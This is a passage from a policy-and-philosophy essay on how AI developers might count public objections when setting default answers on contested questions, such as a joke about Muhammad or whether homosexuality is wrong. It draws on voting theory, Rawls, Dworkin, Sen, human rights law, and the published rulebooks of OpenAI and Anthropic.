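All these rules depend on what people report, and a rule that gives objectors power also gives people a reason to overstate their objections. Suppose 20 people find the joke about the prophet intolerable and six others merely dislike it. If the six also rank it last and mark it as unacceptable, the disapproval veto core blocks it. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully. Participants in CoVal had little reason to misreport their views, but campaign groups would have a reason if the answers determined what a chatbot tells a billion users.

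Ianovski and Kondratev study strategic voting under Moulin's rule, where a voter can sometimes gain by blocking an option she would not honestly block, or by sparing one she would. They show that a computer can quickly find such a vote for someone who judges the outcome by the worst option that survives. She would need to know how everyone else was voting, which is hard in a secret survey but easier for an organised campaign with good polling.

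Averaging is also vulnerable to lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make a model trained on human feedback almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. But a method that never rewards lying can, with *k* raters, deliver as little as 1/*k* of the welfare that the best model would provide. The proof of this limit relies on a classic theorem in voting theory, under which such a method must essentially either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

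Their proposed compromise uses medians instead of averages, and under some extra assumptions it leaves raters little to gain by lying. A median resists exaggeration because an extreme rating moves it no further than a moderate one on the same side. But this also makes it insensitive to a minority. If 80 people rate the joke at 9 and 20 rate it at 0, the median is 9, even if the 20 are sincere.

Halpern and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who accept many options. If every member of a group accepts at least three of four answers, their best rule guarantees that a group of more than 25% won't unanimously reject the winner. If each member accepts only one answer, the group must exceed 75% for the same guarantee. Someone who rejects everything except her favourite therefore loses influence. But she could regain it by saying she accepts answers that have no chance of winning. The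 rule would also penalise a believer who sincerely finds three of the four answers intolerable.

### Who writes the answers?

Which answers the developer puts to a vote can matter as much as the voting rule. If the developer adds six harmless replies to the four in the example, a united minority that ranks the joke last needs only 11 people instead of 26 to block it.

An unbalanced set of answers can favour one side heavily. If a grieving user could receive one of nine secular replies or one religious reply, the disapproval veto core would let 11 of 100 people block the religious reply if they ranked it last and rejected it. Blocking a secular reply would take 91 believers if they all ranked the religious reply first and that secular reply second. This bias is likely if a developer only collects a model's usual answers, because Meta's survey found that models seldom wrote traditional answers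 unless researchers asked for a range of values.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) use the mix of answers to measure how much influence each group deserves. In their example, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Because nearly all the other answers are better, even a minority of slightly more than 1% can block the insult. The paper contrasts this with the Schulze method, a voting rule designed so that adding copies of an option doesn't change the result. That method would in effect count all the neutral summaries as one option, so a slim majority that preferred the insult could make it win.

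*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) argues the opposite about training on human feedback: adding near-copies of an answer should barely change what a model learns. Which approach fits depends on where the answers come from. The number of similar answers is informative if they come from a representative sample of the public, but not if a developer happened to write nine versions of the same reply. Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In their experiments, they asked a model to write from the perspectives of randomly drawn people, but ChatGPT also supplied those people's preferences, so they didn't test the result with a real minority.

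Their method does solve one practical problem, that a model can write more answers than anyone could rank. A developer can draw a random sample of answers and ask a random sample of people which one they like least. The sample size needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of the population. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many answers and questions.

### Persons or states?

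Someone has to decide who gets a vote before objections can be counted. Suppose 60 of the 100 people live in one large country and the others live in eight small countries, with five people in each. If everyone in four of the small countries ranks the joke last and rejects it, the 20 objectors are too few to block it under either veto core. If each country gets one vote instead, four out of nine can easily block it. If only the large country objects, its 60 people can block the joke when votes are counted by person, but not when they are counted by country, because it is only one of nine.

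If votes are counted by person, a few populous countries hold most of the power. Counting by country instead hides minorities within each country and requires deciding who speaks for it. If governments cast the votes, rulers could veto criticism of themselves, which is close to Buchanan and Keohane's objection to requiring every state's consent. The Council of the European Union combines both methods, since most of its decisions need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A developer could also use both counts, and block an answer either when it fails one of them or only when it fails both.

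Even counting people requires deciding whom to include. If the developer surveys only its current users, it will miss people who have already left over a contested value. If it surveys the general public, people who will never use the assistant can block answers for those who rely on it.

Voting rules don't bind governments either. With four answers and one vote per user, a country with 4% of an assistant's users could not block an answer on its own under either veto core, but its ministry could still cut off all of those users.

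## Which objections should be allowed to decide a default?

A developer can count objections with a voting rule, but the count doesn't show which ones deserve weight. Suppose 30 of 100 people reject an answer because it treats gay people as equal citizens, and another 30 reject a different answer because it calls gay people diseased. A developer that gives in to the first group might gain accepted legitimacy and lose deserved legitimacy.

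Philosophers have proposed several ways to sort objections, and two requests to an AI assistant show where they differ. One user asks whether homosexuality is wrong, and another asks for a joke about the Prophet Muhammad.

### Terms that different believers can accept

John Rawls asked how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality could share one set of political institutions. His answer in *Political Liberalism* (1993) was an *overlapping consensus*, in which a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He counted only "reasonable" doctrines, whose followers are willing to live on fair terms with people who disagree, so a demand that one religion govern everybody does not count.

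The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in. He considered three possible sources for these principles: an overlapping consensus on human rights, the choices people would make if they didn't know their own position in society, and democratic procedures such as voting.

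On homosexuality, people on both sides could not accept either "it is a sin" or "there is nothing wrong with it" as the assistant's answer, but they might accept a fair account of what people believe and why. Whether to joke about a prophet is harder to settle. Most people could probably accept a rule that the assistant treat all religions alike, but that rule would allow it to joke about every prophet or about none.

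Rawls also designed his theory for democracies, whose citizens have some tradition of toleration. He asked for less in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which deals with relations between countries. He imagined Kazanistan, a Muslim country that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions, and argued that liberal countries should accept it as an equal member of international society. A global assistant has users in Sweden and in places like Kazanistan. Both groups could accept far fewer terms than Swedes could agree on among themselves.

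### Preferences about other people's lives

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, about what a person gets for herself, from *external preferences*, about what other people should get. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, or because they think the theatre is immoral. Dworkin argued that if the town counts their wishes, it counts the swimmers' interests twice.

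By this standard, an assistant should give full weight to a believer's wish not to come across jokes about Muhammad, but none to her wish that a stranger in Denmark not read them. It should tell such jokes to people who ask for them and never volunteer them. A father who believes homosexuality is a sin has no say over what the assistant tells a gay man in another city. It is less clear whether the father has a say over what it tells his 14-year-old son, whose upbringing is partly his business.

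The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody's interests count twice in Dworkin's example. The swimmer and her admirer each have one preference, and ignoring the admirer's would treat them unequally. Dworkin's rule also excludes kind preferences, not just hostile ones. A straight woman's wish that an assistant not insult gay people is an external preference, so the rule would exclude it.

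The economist Amartya Sen described another difficulty in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but he would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man controls his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Yet both men would prefer that Prude read it instead. Sen proved that no rule can both guarantee people even a small sphere of private choice and always respect a unanimous preference.

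Something similar could happen with jokes. Suppose a Christian and a Muslim each enjoy jokes about the other's religion. Each gains 1 point from getting such jokes and loses 3 from knowing that the other gets them. Each ends up at −2 if the assistant gives both of them the jokes and at 0 if it refuses both, so both prefer that it refuse. A developer who discounts external preferences would count only the two gains of 1 and allow the jokes.

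Dworkin's defenders can reply that the same arithmetic would justify banning gay relationships wherever enough neighbours strongly objected to them. This seems a good reason to disregard what people think of a stranger's private conversation. That reason is weaker when the stranger posts the joke on a public page where believers will see it, because the joke then affects their own experience.

### A floor of human rights

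A developer could instead treat certain rights as a minimum that no local objection can lower. International bodies have given fairly specific guidance on gay sex and blasphemy. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, found that Tasmania's laws against gay sex violated the right to privacy. In its *General Comment No. 34* (2011), the committee wrote that blasphemy laws are incompatible with the covenant, except where they target religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

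This leaves a developer more freedom than it may seem to. The right to tell a joke without going to prison doesn't oblige a company to write the joke. An assistant could decline every joke about a prophet without violating anybody's rights, but helping the police find someone who had told one would violate that person's rights. It could also explain that many religious traditions condemn gay sex, but helping an official identify gay students would violate the students' rights.

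The floor is itself a contested value. Saudi Arabia's objections to the Universal Declaration were an early example. In 1990 members of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted the *Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam*, which protects free expression only where it doesn't conflict with Islamic law. European judges don't fully agree with the UN committee either. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a €480 fine for a woman who had suggested that Muhammad was a paedophile, partly because Austria wanted to protect religious peace.

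Disagreement about a right doesn't show that the right is mistaken, since slave owners opposed abolition. But a developer that appeals to human rights still has to choose whose interpretation to follow. Protections against murder, torture and slavery have far more support around the world than a right to mock religion or to marry someone of the same sex. For a similar reason, Rawls kept his list of international human rights short, including life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience, but not equal political rights. A short list is easier to defend everywhere, but it would leave a gay user with less protection than he has under *Toonen*.

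### Leaving the matter to governments

A company in San Francisco has no mandate from Thais or Nigerians, which may be a reason to follow their governments' rules. In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), the political theorist Michael Walzer made the related argument that foreigners should presume a government fits its people's history and culture unless the lack of fit is radically apparent, as when it massacres or enslaves them. David Luban replied in *The Romance of the Nation-State* (1980) that Walzer was confusing a people with the state that rules it. Both were writing about military intervention. Refusing to follow a government's rules is less serious than invading its country, so a company needs less evidence of a misfit before it refuses.

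On homosexuality, governments often do speak for most of their people. Very few Nigerians told Pew that society should accept it, so a developer can't dismiss Nigeria's laws as its rulers' whim. For the reason Dworkin gave, majority support still doesn't settle what the assistant should tell a gay Nigerian. Many governments that punish blasphemy could also claim popular support, though fear of prosecution makes it hard to tell how much they have.

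That problem is worst when a ruler objects to criticism of himself. A leader who forbids criticism also removes the best way to find out whether his people agree with the ban. His objection to a satirical pamphlet is therefore the weakest evidence of what they want, even though a developer may find it the hardest to ignore because he can block the service.

A developer could give more weight to a government that voters can remove, and to an order the public can read and an independent court can review. Turkey's Constitutional Court, for example, eventually rejected the government's ban on Wikipedia. Obeying a law in one country doesn't require a developer to make it the default elsewhere, or to hide what it has left out.

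### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's Model Spec combines several of these positions. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the first version's defaults, which included an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. The February 2025 version went further, holding that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion" unless the model would cause significant harm, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

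The version OpenAI (2025) published that October gives detailed instructions for moral questions. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should present the strongest arguments for each position, but give more space to positions with wider acceptance and better evidence. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should say clearly that these are wrong. OpenAI thus looks for terms that most people can accept, but treats human rights as a minimum.

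The question of whether homosexuality is a sin seems to belong in the same category as euthanasia. It is less clear where to put the question of whether gay sex should be a crime. Anyone who accepts the ruling in *Toonen* would treat criminalisation as a violation of fundamental rights, but many governments would not. Genocide and slavery are too extreme as examples to help a reader place this question.

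Users can also ask for one side of an argument. OpenAI gives the example of a request to argue that Stalin was a good leader, and wants the model to comply while noting the millions of deaths. But no user or business can switch off the ban on content that insults or demeans people for their religion or sexual orientation. A joke that presents Muslims as stupid would clearly break this rule. A joke about Muhammad might not, because he is a religious figure rather than a group of living people, though many Muslims would find that distinction unconvincing.

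In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it wants few rules that users can't change, because otherwise it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also promises never to use its standing instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. But one of the three goals it lists for interpreting ambiguous rules is keeping its own "license to operate". This could give weight to a government's threat simply because the government can carry it out. That power is a reason to care about accepted legitimacy, but it has no bearing on whether the government's objection is good.

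OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the Spec as reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what they seem to want to hear. An Egyptian who writes in Arabic and uses religious phrases should therefore get the balanced answer about homosexuality unless she asks for an Islamic one.

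The revision also added a default of following relevant social norms, which could conflict with the rule on objectivity. In some places, for example, the norm is not to discuss homosexuality as an open question. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and reports that the red lines are unchanged. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

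### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules, but the two companies want much the same behaviour on contested subjects. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It should also be able to argue for a view it doesn't hold in terms that people who hold it would recognise.

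Anthropic limits Claude's default reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it. A business can change this default, for instance to give students one-sided arguments for debate practice. No one can change the hard constraints, a short list of rules about extreme harms.

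| | OpenAI, October 2025 Spec | Anthropic, January 2026 constitution |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should state openly | Genocide and slavery are wrong; well-supported facts | Well-supported facts, even unwelcome ones |
| What it should leave to the user | Euthanasia, affirmative action, taxes on the wealthy | Abortion and similar disputes over values |
| What it should refuse whoever asks | Demeaning content about protected groups, political manipulation aimed at particular people, praise for violent extremism | Help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, child sexual abuse material, illegitimate seizures of extreme power |

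The last row contains only examples. Anthropic also expects Claude to refuse many harmful requests outside its list of hard constraints, using judgment instead of a fixed rule. The list doesn't mention blasphemy or homosexuality, so Claude's response to the joke depends on that judgment. This lets Claude consider whether the user is a comedian or wants to torment a classmate, but makes it harder for an outsider to predict what it will do. Claude can also fall well short of even-handedness in practice, as it did with political flyers in the Oversight Board's tests.

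### Is neutrality a stance?

Both documents rely on someone deciding which questions are open and which are settled. A devout user may consider the wrongness of blasphemy as settled as that of slavery. A gay user may feel the same about his right to live as he does, and resent an assistant that treats it as a topic for debate. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* calls OpenAI naive or disingenuous for implying that "important context" can be separated from controversy. OpenAI partly concedes the point. It acknowledges that its approach may be controversial because the model may stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong, and it calls refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda".

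The rule about giving more space to widely accepted views is another choice presented as neutrality. Under this rule, a proportionate answer about homosexuality would look very different in Sweden and in Nigeria. A critic in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of an earlier version, worried that the company was letting popular opinion determine what counts as true. The critic proposed that a model should separate facts from value judgments and label each. This would work fairly well for the question about homosexuality. The assistant could say plainly that major medical bodies don't consider it an illness, then explain that people disagree about its morality because they start from different religious and ethical beliefs.

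Even this answer isn't neutral in its effects. It could weaken a young believer's confidence that her church's teaching is the only possible view. Rawls accepted that no political arrangement could be neutral in its effects, and asked only that it not aim to favour one doctrine. A developer can reasonably claim to be neutral in that limited sense.

Declining to lecture is also different from having no position. A doctor can treat a smoker without lecturing him and still think smoking is harmful. The raters who rejected the answer against eating beef mostly disliked being told what to do, so this restraint has some value to users even if it isn't perfectly neutral. The companies' documents differ slightly on this. One of OpenAI's approved replies to a question about affirmative action begins by denying that the model has opinions, while Anthropic lets Claude acknowledge that it has a view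 and politely decline to share it. Anthropic's approach seems more honest, because most models consistently lean towards secular and self-expressive answers in surveys.

### Four ways to respond

An assistant can answer directly, describe the disagreement, ask what the user wants, or decline. Each default is likely to offend different people:

| Default | Is homosexuality wrong? | A joke about Muhammad |
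|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | "No" offends many religious conservatives; "yes" offends gay people and most liberals | Many Muslims, and governments that punish blasphemy |
| Describe the disagreement | People on either side who consider the matter settled | The user, who wanted a joke and got an essay |
| Ask | Users who wanted an answer and suspect evasion | Few people at first, but the assistant must still decide once the user replies |
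| Decline | Gay users who need help, and people who regard silence as censorship | Defenders of free speech, especially if the assistant jokes about Jesus |

Describing the disagreement over homosexuality probably offends fewer people deeply than the other options. It mostly hurts people like a frightened gay teenager, who may hear "some people think you are wrong" when he needs reassurance. If the assistant first asks whether he is worried about his health, his faith or his family, it can give him facts and support without ruling on anyone's theology. Declining to answer is the worst default for him, and it would also leave a religious user without an account of her own tradition.

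Describing a disagreement doesn't work as well for the joke, because the user has asked for a piece of writing, not an opinion. The system can either tell a joke that doesn't demean Muslims or decline. A developer who accepts Dworkin's argument would have the system tell it, since only the person who asked has to read it, while one who gives more weight to how believers feel about jokes they never see would have it decline. Either default is defensible, because a user who is refused the joke loses little, and a believer who never sees it can avoid the subject.

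It is much harder to defend an assistant that mocks Jesus but won't joke about Muhammad because its developer fears a boycott or a block. The developer would be weighing the threat instead of the reason behind it, and Christians who noticed would learn that threats work.
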